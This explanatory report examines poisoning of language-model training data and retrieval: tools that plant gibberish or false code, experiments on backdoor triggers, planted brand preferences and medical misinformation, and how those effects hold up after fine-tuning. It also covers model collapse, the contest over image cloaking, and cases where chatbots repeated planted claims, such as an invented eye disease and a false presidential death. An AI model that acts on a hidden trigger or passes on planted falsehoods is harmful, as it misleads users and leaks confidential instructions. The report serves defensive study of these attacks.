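A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent when the errors in their training data were random and 48.8 percent when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The second score was just below 50 percent because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In a similar experiment, 3-billion-parameter models scored 56.6 percent with random errors and 49.3 percent with a consistent rule.

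Models favor correct solutions less than many tests suggest. The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which overstates the preference because the probability of a wrong answer is split among many wrong solutions. On this test, the 86-million-parameter models assigned the correct solution a higher probability in 87 percent of cases. They still solved more problems after training with random errors (52.8 percent) than with consistent ones (35.5 percent).

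Random errors got less probability than their frequency would predict, even when they were in the majority. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution got 36.1 percent of the probability, although it made up only 20 percent of the solutions. When the errors followed a consistent rule, frequency determined which solution the models preferred. They preferred the false rule in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed it, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did. One consistent false rule of a different design did somewhat worse than its frequency would predict, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for this exception.

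Poison Fountain's errors are more like the random ones, since they vary from document to document. That variation should weaken their effect wherever the truth follows a pattern, as it does in arithmetic and much of programming. It may not weaken errors about isolated facts. A model can't work out which cities have a baseball team from the rules of the game, so it has to rely on other pages.

### Medical misinformation and planted opinions

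The best-known experiment on false statements is a 2025 study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. The team simulated an attack by inserting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ, a US government health agency. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of AI, reports that with misinformation in just 0.001 percent of the training data, harmful responses to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

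This result is much closer to what Poison Fountain's developer hopes for than a backdoor is, because false but readable text made harmful answers more common. So little may have been enough because it competed mainly with other text on the same subject. Suppose that 0.01 percent of a corpus discusses a particular treatment. Misinformation about it that makes up 0.001 percent of the corpus would then equal a tenth of the text on that treatment.

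Even 0.001 percent of a commercial corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 150 million tokens, or about 300,000 pages of 500 tokens each. These pages would all have to be about medicine and survive filtering. Poison Fountain spreads its errors over many subjects, so the same amount of its text would affect any one subject much less.

The number of planted tokens may matter more than their share here too. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of influence with opinions about rival brands, such as Citroën and Renault. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, replacing up to 0.1 percent of the tokens with planted claims. They then gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two brand names, and recorded which sentence each model assigned a higher probability.

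The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the planted brand in 52.5 percent of cases after clean training, 63.7 percent with 0.001 percent planted text, and 71.2 percent with 0.01 percent. Raising the planted share to 0.1 percent barely increased the preference further.

Each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can work out how many planted tokens it saw. The rows below compare models that read similar amounts of planted text mixed with very different amounts of clean text:

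| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of planted tokens had similar effects on the smaller and larger models, although the larger one was trained on nearly 11 times as much text. Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this, and the larger model may simply have learned more from each example. But the pattern is what we would expect if ordinary web text contains few direct comparisons of the two brands. The clean models had almost no preference between the brands, so the planted claims had little existing bias to counteract.

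The team also planted only 40 distinct claims for each pair of names. At about 50 tokens per claim, even the 284,000 tokens in the table repeat each one roughly 140 times. Most of the shift faded after fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of how a finished assistant would behave.

Planted facts can also affect how a model reasons. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on false facts and then asked them to justify the false answers. After moderate exposure, the models wrote coherent arguments for those answers. With more exposure, they still recalled the false facts, but their writing became repetitive and lost its logical structure. The prompts supplied the false answers and required a justification, so the coherent arguments don't prove that the models would have made the same claims unprompted.

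None of these experiments used text from a deployed tool. The researchers planted text to cause a specific effect and then tested for that effect, which made it much easier to find. To test Poison Fountain in a similar way, researchers would have to train one model with its output and one without, then look for errors across every subject the tool covers.

### Faulty code

Most of Poison Fountain's code is defective and could get through a public pipeline for source code. It is less certain that the code would make a model worse at programming, because nobody seems to have trained one on it. The closest evidence comes from deliberate attacks.

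Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which poisoned data changed the behaviour of code-completion models, but researchers had designed that data to do so. According to Anthropic, previous work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code than to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues leave open whether planted text could teach a coding model to insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. Their own backdoor only required the model to reproduce a fixed command, which is much simpler to learn.

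Code from Poison Fountain might teach a model a specific mistake, such as misusing a particular function. Thousands of correct examples would compete with it if the function were popular, but there might be only a handful if it were obscure. Even then, Poison Fountain would have to repeat the same mistake, and its defects vary.

The code might also teach a model to make errors in general. Because the code looks normal, the model can't easily treat it as a separate kind of text, as it can with random words. A rough calculation suggests that the effect would still be small. If Poison Fountain supplied 0.1 percent of all the code in a corpus and two-thirds of it was defective, a model that reproduced those frequencies would write defective programs of this kind about 0.07 percent of the time. These would add to the errors it learns from human programmers, who also publish plenty of faulty code.

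Later training can correct some of these errors, because a computer can check code by running it. In one common method, a model writes many solutions to a programming task, and a program runs each one against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the solutions that passed and less likely to produce those that failed.

Suppose a model has learned to write a function called "largest" that returns the smallest number in a list. A test gives the function the list 3, 9, 4 and expects 9. The function returns 3 and fails the test, so the model becomes less likely to write it that way again. Calls to functions that don't exist are even easier to catch, since the program usually crashes when it reaches them. This corrects the mistake whether it came from planted code or a careless programmer.

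This kind of training had little effect on the backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. They rewarded their models for completing computer tasks correctly, which greatly improved accuracy on ordinary tasks. But the backdoor's success rate in the largest model went from 91.3 to 92.7 percent with one trigger and from 13.8 to 10.5 percent with another. Presumably the trigger never appeared in the training tasks, so the model was never penalised for responding to it.

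An ordinary programming mistake has no such protection, because it turns up whenever the model writes that kind of code. Tests can still miss it if they don't run the faulty part. For example, a program with two branches swapped in the code that handles a full disk can pass every test in which the disk has space. Tests also rarely check comments and documentation, so a model could write a working program whose documentation recommends Python 3.20.

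## Does the damage last?

The most recent experiment found that planted claims mostly fade when developers fine-tune a model, although an earlier one found that more of their effect remained. Hidden triggers tend to last longer. A new model doesn't inherit the old one's faults directly, but its developers may train it on the same archived pages. In the long run, the outcome depends on whether filters keep up with the tools used to plant nonsense, and the people who build filters have the advantage of being able to respond to tools already in use.

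### After fine-tuning

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to plant text in pretraining data and test whether its effects survived in the finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of them planted. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations, and again on pairs of better and worse answers. Of four planted behaviours, three survived:

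- **Gibberish after a trigger** survived. Some of the models wrote gibberish in response to every test prompt that contained the trigger.
- **Repeating the prompt after a trigger**, which could expose a company's confidential instructions, survived. Models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
- **Obeying harmful requests after a trigger** did not measurably survive. The poisoned models were about as safe as clean ones, though the trigger often made them incoherent.
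- **Favouring one side of a comparison** survived, for products and for facts, and needed no trigger. One model wrote that Texas is smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

The last behaviour is the closest to a fluent falsehood on a website, because it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

The team tested smaller shares only for the gibberish backdoor. It worked about as well at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, and clearly persisted at 0.001 percent, or 1 million tokens.

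These results probably overstate the damage that nonsense on ordinary web pages would do. The planted documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant so that their effects would carry over to a chatbot. The models had also trained on only about 5 percent of the text used in a full training run.

Graf and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on the models they had trained to prefer one rival brand to another, such as Citroën to Renault. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. The table shows how much more often models with 0.1 percent planted text in their pretraining data preferred the planted brand than clean models of the same size did.

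| Parameters | Rise before fine-tuning | Rise after fine-tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Models of all five sizes learned the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the larger ones kept much less of it after fine-tuning. The reason is unclear, but larger models may learn more from the same fine-tuning examples.

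Planting more text didn't make more of the preference last in the largest model. The remaining rise was 2.3 points when planted text made up 0.001 percent of the data, 3.3 points at 0.01 percent and 2.6 points at 0.1 percent. The test used only 20 held-out examples for each pair of brands, so differences this small could be due to chance. But the poisoned models still showed a stronger preference than the clean ones at every model size and every share of planted text, which suggests that some of the effect remained.

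Even that trace depended on the format. The models in the table were trained on claims formatted as a chat, with user and assistant labels. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, which made the text more like an ordinary web page, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still gained 18.2 points in pretraining, but after fine-tuning it was 0.3 points below the clean model.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even though they spread their planted text over 100 comparisons, or about 1 million tokens each. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in the later experiment was trained on about 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands and retained almost none of the effect. The difference most likely comes from fine-tuning, for which the teams used different examples and methods. If so,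 how long a planted claim lasts depends heavily on what a company does after pretraining, and companies do far more at that stage than either team did.

Fine-tuning may also hide a preference without erasing it. General chat examples presumably contain little about Citroën, so it isn't obvious why they would change what a model has learned about the brand. They do change how the model answers questions, and the old preference might still show up in response to other kinds of prompts.

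Fine-tuning examples, however, don't contain the secret trigger phrase. This would explain why the gibberish backdoor survived, as did the one that Hu and colleagues planted in models that operate a computer. Safety training does teach models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why the third behaviour in the list disappeared. An earlier, widely cited experiment on "sleeper agents" found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but the researchers had inserted them after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data.

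### After more clean text

Pretraining continues after a model has trained on a planted page. Souly and colleagues, who ran the 250-document experiment, tested how further training on clean text affects a backdoor. They used the half-trained model they had taught to switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained the model on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

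The backdoor slowly weakened during clean training, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the planted text into the earlier training. In one case it weakened faster at first than in another, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three cases to compare and did not draw a general rule from them. They concluded that clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings, but they didn't test whether theirs would survive realistic fine-tuning.

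Those 1,700 steps are only about 1 percent of that model's full pretraining, so a backdoor learned early in a commercial run would have to last through far more clean text than that. But developers usually mix web text through the whole run, so some planted pages would come near the end, with little clean text after them.

### What the next model inherits

Companies normally pretrain a major new model from scratch. Its internal numbers start out random, so it doesn't inherit what the previous model learned from planted text. Some of that could return if developers use the old model to write or rewrite training text, but planted text mainly affects a new model when developers include it in the training data again.

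Archives keep that text available. A maze page that Common Crawl stored in 2025 will still be there for anyone who builds a corpus in 2030, even if the owner has since switched the maze off. Archives can also preserve edits that a site's editors undo within minutes. Wikipedia, for example, regularly publishes copies of all its articles. Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite earlier research which found that an attacker who timed edits to land just before a copy was made could have altered at least 6.5 percent of the English edition.

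Some pipelines, including the one for Dolma 3, use blocklists of web addresses. Once developers add a site to the list, they can drop its pages from every past and future crawl without examining the text. Blocking by address is particularly useful against Poison Fountain, whose text has no recurring passages to search for.

Zhang and colleagues, who traced the output of the poisoning tools, suggest finding the sites by reading the forums where people announce them. That would have caught only a minority of the output that Common Crawl stored in the first half of 2026, because most of it came from two undisclosed sites belonging to iocaine's developer. Those two are easy to guess, but an ordinary blog that passes on Poison Fountain's text under its own address is much harder to find, and blocking the central service doesn't block the blog. Blocking the blog would also remove its real articles,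 which some owners want.

To catch comment spam, Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating new material as higher risk. The check might also expose Poison Fountain, because its text changes completely between visits, but not Nepenthes, where each page stays the same.

If a company discovers planted text after training a model, deleting the pages helps only with future training data. It doesn't change the model, and Graf and colleagues note that a repair may require retraining it from scratch.

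### Would gibberish cause model collapse?

The makers of Nepenthes hope for model collapse, which would worsen as each generation of models trains on text produced by the one before it.

A simple calculation shows how it starts. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of N, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If the model writes N new documents, the probability that none of them contains the fact is

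(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 0.37

A second model that trains only on those documents has a 37 percent chance of missing the fact. If it does, no later model can recover it. A fact that appears in three documents has a 5 percent chance of vanishing in one generation. Rare material therefore disappears first, and the text becomes more uniform over time. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors copy and add to.

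Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024) that language models can degrade when trained on the output of earlier models. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original articles in every generation, the decline was much smaller.

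The main reply came the same year from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that nobody deletes the old web when new text appears, so generated text accumulates alongside real text and doesn't replace it. They compared the two situations mathematically for linear regression, which fits a simple formula to noisy data. After n generations, the error grows in proportion to

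- n, if each generation's data replaces the last
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the data accumulates

The second sum stays below about 1.65 however many generations there are, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Small language models behaved similarly. Their loss kept rising when generated stories replaced the real ones, but not when generated stories accumulated alongside the real ones.

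Later work has narrowed the disagreement. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of generated data can eventually stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. This is milder than getting worse with every generation, but accumulation alone doesn't rule it out. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight meanings of "model collapse" in the research and argued that the catastrophic versions depend on conditions that don't match how companies train models. Companies now add machine-written text to training data on purpose, as Yandex did with its rewritten encyclopedia pages.

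Planted gibberish doesn't meet the conditions for catastrophic collapse. Collapse requires a loop in which one model's errors enter the next model's training data and grow there. A Markov generator isn't part of that loop because it works from a fixed sample of text, often human-written, that the site owner supplies. Its output doesn't get worse with each generation of language models. Gibberish also doesn't replace real text in the archives, and it probably makes up a tiny share of a training corpus.

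The result about a fixed share is more relevant, though it applies better to false claims than to gibberish. In the regression problem that Dohmatob and colleagues analysed, real and generated examples look alike and differ only in their answers, so the model can't learn to treat them differently. Poison Fountain's text similarly resembles real documentation, unlike a page of random words.

### The precedent of image cloaking

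Artists have been in a contest with image models since 2023, which is the best evidence of how a contest over text might go. The two leading tools, Glaze and Nightshade, come from a team at the University of Chicago and alter a picture in ways people hardly notice. Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to damage the model.

A person who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune an image model on a few of the artist's pictures. Glaze alters the pictures so that the model detects a different style. A realistic charcoal portrait, for example, might register as an abstract painting. The original paper, *Glaze* (2023), reported that the protection withstood attempts to smooth it away. It acknowledged that a forger could still use older, unprotected pictures and that future techniques might defeat the protection.

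Nightshade is closer to Poison Fountain. As Shan, Ding and colleagues observed in *Nightshade* (2023), an image model trains on billions of pictures, but on relatively few for any one concept. Nightshade could therefore corrupt a model's response to a particular prompt with fewer than 100 altered pictures, whereas earlier attacks had typically needed to control about 20 percent of the training data. False claims do best on obscure subjects for much the same reason. Nightshade has no effect on pictures that companies have already collected, as Shan confirmed in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023).

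In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported the first serious setback in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. Glaze protected the art much less well when they switched to a different standard fine-tuning program, even before they tried to defeat it. They then cleaned the pictures with ordinary image-processing methods, the most practical of which added random noise and used an image-enlarging model to repair the result. When people compared imitations based on the cleaned pictures with imitations based on unprotected ones, the best method could make the two indistinguishable in quality.

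Hönig and colleagues consider the weakness inherent because artists have to act first and can't change a picture's protection once somebody has downloaded it. The person training the model can wait for a better method of getting around it or try several. New versions of two of the tools, including Glaze, came out after the study ended and failed against the same methods.

The Glaze team conceded in its reply that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on the second. It argued that cleaning also destroys part of the original picture, especially in faces and textured work. It later added that the researchers' own program gave better results than the copy it had first tested. The team released version 2.1 with extra protection against the attack. It rejected the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, comparing Glaze to antivirus programs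 and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them.

The comparison with antivirus software holds only for new pictures, which an artist can protect with the latest version of Glaze. An antivirus update protects the whole computer from then on, but a new version of Glaze does nothing for copies that somebody has already saved. The team acknowledges this limit on its website, where it calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and hopes that it will protect artists until laws and regulations catch up.

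Nightshade's turn came in 2025. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can download the tools. They ran the tools on pictures of their own, which gave them examples of protected images from which a program could learn what the changes look like. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which used the program to study both tools, LightShed plays down the content of a picture, estimates the changes that remain, and subtracts them:

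cleaned picture = protected picture − estimated changes

LightShed detected 99.98 percent of the Nightshade pictures in its tests and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, it would miss about 200 out of a million Nightshade pictures. Fewer than 100 can be enough to corrupt a model's output for one prompt, but the 200 missed pictures would be spread over many subjects.

Shan and colleagues argue that if companies learn to recognise Nightshade pictures and leave them out, the tool has worked as a "do not train" label. DailyAI quotes a similar statement from the Nightshade team, that the goal is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed data more expensive. LightShed weakens this argument because it can clean the pictures as well as detect them, so a company could train on them anyway. Its makers share the program only on request and for research, but a large AI company could presumably build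 its own.

Like the Glaze team, LightShed's makers expect the contest to continue. They told the University of Cambridge that they want to "co-evolve defenses" with artists. By then, artists had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. Researchers have kept finding ways around such protections. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) makes the same point as Hönig and colleagues, that the defender gets only one chance to protect a picture.

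### New versions of the text tools

Poison Fountain changes much faster than the image tools. Zhang and colleagues report that its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, roughly one every two weeks. The text comes from a central service, so a new version takes effect immediately on every website that uses it, without any action by the owners, whereas an artist updating to a new version of an image tool has to process each picture again.

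This speed helps only with pages that crawlers haven't collected yet. A company can store today's pages and, once it has a better filter, apply it to the whole collection before training the next model. Souly and colleagues argue that defenders have this advantage against poisoning in general, because the attacker has to choose the planted text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

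A company could also copy LightShed's approach. Poison Fountain sends samples to anyone who requests them, so a company could collect as many as it needed and train a classifier to recognise them. Nobody seems to have published such a classifier, so it is unclear how well it would work. The false statements vary too much for a classifier to rely on them, but text from a single generator may share stylistic patterns. Each new version of the generator could change those patterns, and the company would then need new samples.

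Filtering planted text is easier than cleaning pictures in one respect. A Nightshade picture is still a real artwork that a company may want, so LightShed removes the changes and keeps the picture. A page from a maze has no real content to save, so the company can throw it away. ShieldFont is the exception among the text tools, because anyone who reads the page as a browser displays it still sees the real article.

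The experiment with page formats showed that small changes by either side can have large effects. A developer who found the right format could quickly make a maze far more successful, and a company that noticed could undo the gain with one new rule.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of poisoning relies on a few developers who maintain a shared service. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the forum devoted to it. If these developers stopped, the websites that forward crawlers to the service would have nothing new to serve, while the filters built against it would still work.

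## When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, has its training been corrupted?

When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, its training usually hasn't been corrupted. In most of the well-known cases, the chatbot found the claim through a web search, and the trained model had not changed. The case of an invented eye disease is less certain, because chatbots repeated it for long enough that companies could have trained new models on it. Only a change in the model counts as durable corruption, but a chatbot's answer can look the same whether the claim came from training or from a search.

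### Two routes to an answer

Suppose a planted page names an imaginary keeper of a real lighthouse, and a chatbot later gives that name. The name may have come from the chatbot's training data, if a crawler collected the page months earlier and the page wasn't removed during data curation.

The name may also have come through retrieval. After receiving the question, the system searches for relevant pages and gives the model text from them along with the question. The model writes its answer from that text, and the next conversation starts without the page.

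Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of retrieval in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. Some systems fetch the page live, while others use an index, a store of pages that the AI company or a search engine collected in advance. Building an index looks much like gathering training data, since both involve crawling pages and storing them. But the system only looks things up in the index, and the model doesn't learn from it.

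| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually months, until the company releases a model trained on the page | Hours or days |
| Reach | Anyone who uses the model, even without web access | Only people whose questions lead to the page, but possibly on several companies' chatbots |
| Duration | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes the claim | Until the page leaves the index or other pages displace it |

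Retrieved text doesn't seem to stay in the model. In *Do LLMs Retain or Leak Retrieved Knowledge?*, the search-marketing company Search Atlas reported that models with web search could answer most questions about a recent event, but no longer gave those answers once the testers disabled search.

Planted text can also influence a chatbot's answers without being used in training. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, researchers at Cornell University copied real Reddit content into a simulation and added false text at the retrieval stage. They concluded that such text can be very convincing to a model.

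### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results) had repeated the ranking, but Claude didn't.

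Chatbots repeated the planted claim within a day, far too fast for training to be the cause. No company collects a page, filters it, trains a model on it and releases the model that quickly. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, nevertheless presented the stunt as an attack on training.

Germain's next step also suggests retrieval. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so he added the words "this is not satire" to it, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. Editing a web page can't change a model that has already finished training.

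Less than four hours after Schneier published his post, a reader of his blog asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, about the ranking and pasted the answer into the comments. The answer correctly described the article as a fake and listed Schneier's blog among the sites that had covered it.

When a chatbot searches the web, a planted page has to compete with the other results. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by publishing a ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot still named him. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his site had an advantage because the BBC and several blogs had repeated the claim, if only to debunk it. His original article had faced hardly any competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search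 figures for the topic show a flat line.

Retrieving a planted claim can do harm even though it doesn't change the model. Germain also found companies influencing AI answers about health and personal finance, in one case with a fake study of a medical product.

### A novelist's cat

In December 2025 the novelist Chuck Wendig, who has no cat, found a claim in Google's AI Overviews that he had one named Boomba, based on a site called "Wengie Wiki". He responded with a blog post about a different imaginary cat, Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath. According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI Overview search results are so dumb*, AI Overviews then cited the blog as a source for that cat.

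By February 2026, the summary described the cat as a joke. Wendig thought PC Gamer's article had probably caused the change, so he wrote another post, Terribleminds' *Vital Cat Update* (2026), insisting that the cat was real and that he kept it despite his allergy. The next day, a reader asked Google whether Wendig was allergic to cats. The answer was that he was allergic but lived with Sir Mewlington anyway, as he had confirmed in a blog post that month.

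The cat was therefore described as a joke in the answer to one question and as real in the answer to another. We would expect this inconsistency from retrieval, because different questions lead to different pages. Together with the citation and the one-day delay, it makes training an unlikely explanation.

### A false report of a president's death

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. The answer cited two websites, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. The story came from a Reddit group that invents absurd news to try to poison AI models. The group had 45,000 subscribers, according to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide).

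The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, treats the case as data poisoning. The group did want to poison training data. But the false answer cited web pages and appeared within weeks of the supposed death, so it is evidence that the group fooled a search feature.

### An invented disease

Bixonimania is a fictitious condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it with her team to show students how information gets into language models. In early 2024 the team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that no other scientists have reviewed). The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake, including a lead author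 whose name translates as "lying loser" and a statement in one of them that the whole paper was made up.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "relatively rare" by April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed the disease to blue light, and ChatGPT discussed whether users' symptoms matched it. Chatbots also eventually suggested bixonimania without being given the name, after Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms and ruled out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies.

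She attributes the result mainly to training. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that commercial models are built largely on Common Crawl, and that she put the word in several sources so that it would seem credible. But she also says that AI systems take in information from the internet in real time.

Retrieval is the better explanation for the answers in April 2024. A few months is very little time to collect the pages, train a model and release it, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Four documents are also very few for a model to learn from. In the experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each useful fact at least 100 times. A made-up word has no competing meanings, so learning it from four documents isn't impossible, but it would be surprising.

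Later answers are harder to classify. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025. By then, companies could have trained new models on the planted pages and on a peer-reviewed paper that cited the invented research as real. Nobody seems to have published a test of those models with search switched off.

### The Pravda network

The most serious dispute concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated them 33 percent of the time. Seven of the ten cited articles from the network.

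Alyukov and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5 percent of the answers and references to the network's sites in 8 percent. They attribute these results mostly to subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and doubt that the network has successfully manipulated the models.

The two studies report different rates of chatbots repeating the claims, but in both, a chatbot citing an article is evidence that it retrieved the article. The network has published so much that some of its articles have probably entered training corpora too, but neither study shows that these articles changed a model.

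### Search settings and dates

One way to tell whether the claim came from retrieval or training is to ask the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval. If it remains, training is the more likely source, provided search really was off.

This can be hard to tell, because the claim may come from a web search rather than from training. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes chatbots as inconsistent about when they search, so an answer may contain retrieved text one time and not the next. Even an "offline" setting may not rule out retrieved text. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a mode that stops live searches but still uses the company's own indexed and cached pages. Testing the model through a programming interface with no search tool is more reliable.

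The wording of the question also affects the result. A model that has never encountered bixonimania might still invent a description when asked what it is, so the tester has to look for a detail that would be hard to guess. A negative result is also inconclusive, because the model may have learned the claim without repeating it in response to that question.

A claim's publication date can rule out training as its source. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so training can't have taught it anything from pages published after that. According to the technology magazine Stuff, the cutoff for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in mid-2026, was December 1, 2025. Germain published his hot-dog article about two months later, so any mention of the story in GPT-5.5's answers had to come from retrieval.

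But cutoffs aren't always so clear. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude, one up to which its knowledge is reliable and a later one for the end of its training data. Only a page published after the later date can be ruled out as training data. Google's Gemini had no strict cutoff, and its core training data extended into early 2026, so the date of Germain's article wouldn't show whether Gemini had trained on it. If a page is older than the cutoff, the dates show only that the model could have trained on it.

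### A different marker for every visitor

A site owner can guard against lucky guesses by putting a unique marker on a page, such as an invented name that appears nowhere else. A chatbot that repeats the name almost certainly got it from the page or a copy. The marker alone doesn't show how the text reached the chatbot, but if the site shows each crawler a different marker, the answer can show which crawler collected the text.

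Seiden and colleagues used this method to find out which crawlers supply which chatbots. They bought 20 web addresses and set up a site at each about people and companies that don't exist. Every site had ten gaps in its text, which the server filled with different details for each visitor. The researchers call these details canary tokens. One crawler might get a page saying that Alice comes from New York and likes ice cream, while another gets a page saying that she comes from Los Angeles and likes pie. If a chatbot later answers that Alice comes from Los Angeles, the text came from the second crawler.

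The researchers counted each combination of user agent and network as a separate visitor, for a total of 4,042. In March and April 2026, after the sites had been online for two months, they asked 22 chatbots about each site. To exclude coincidences, they ignored any match based on a single token. Each token had at least 1,000 possible values, so a random guess would match two of a given visitor's tokens about once in a million attempts.

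They were able to trace text from 18 of the 22 chatbots:

- ChatGPT returned text that the sites had served to OpenAI's search crawler. The researchers didn't trace any of its answers to GPTBot, the training crawler.
- Ten chatbots returned text served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or the search engine Brave. Claude's text came from Brave's crawler, and Gemini's from Google's.
- Six returned text served to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. One of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi, seemed to rotate through many browser names.

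The other four chatbots, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, returned nothing from the sites.

Alibaba's Qwen was among the six, with text served to a visitor that identified itself as Chrome. Silvers attributed disguised requests to Qwen that also claimed to come from Chrome. The match makes that attribution a little more plausible, although Chrome is a very common name to use.

A crawler's name doesn't always reveal whether a chatbot got a text through training or retrieval. Meta's Llama returned text served to the crawler meta-externalagent, which Meta uses both to gather training data and to build an index. Seiden and colleagues think their study mostly captured retrieval, because two months is a short time for text to reach a newly trained model. They suggest that a longer study could investigate training with the same method.

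### Removing the page

Seiden and colleagues showed that a chatbot can still repeat a claim after the page has gone, even if the claim isn't in the model. After the first round of questions, they took ten of their sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that forbade all crawlers. They asked the chatbots about the sites again one week and two weeks later.

Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned text both from offline sites and from sites that forbade crawlers. ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini were still doing so after two weeks. The text must have come from stored copies, which may belong to the AI company or to a search engine. A robots.txt file doesn't delete what crawlers have already collected. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai consistently stopped returning text from both groups of sites, and it started again when the researchers restored the sites.

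If a chatbot stops repeating a claim soon after its page disappears, it was probably retrieving the claim from the web. If it keeps repeating the claim, the claim could be in the model, in a stored copy of the page or on another website that repeated it. Changing the page can be more informative than removing it. If the chatbot's answer changes to match the new version, as seemed to happen with Germain's note about satire, the chatbot is retrieving the text.

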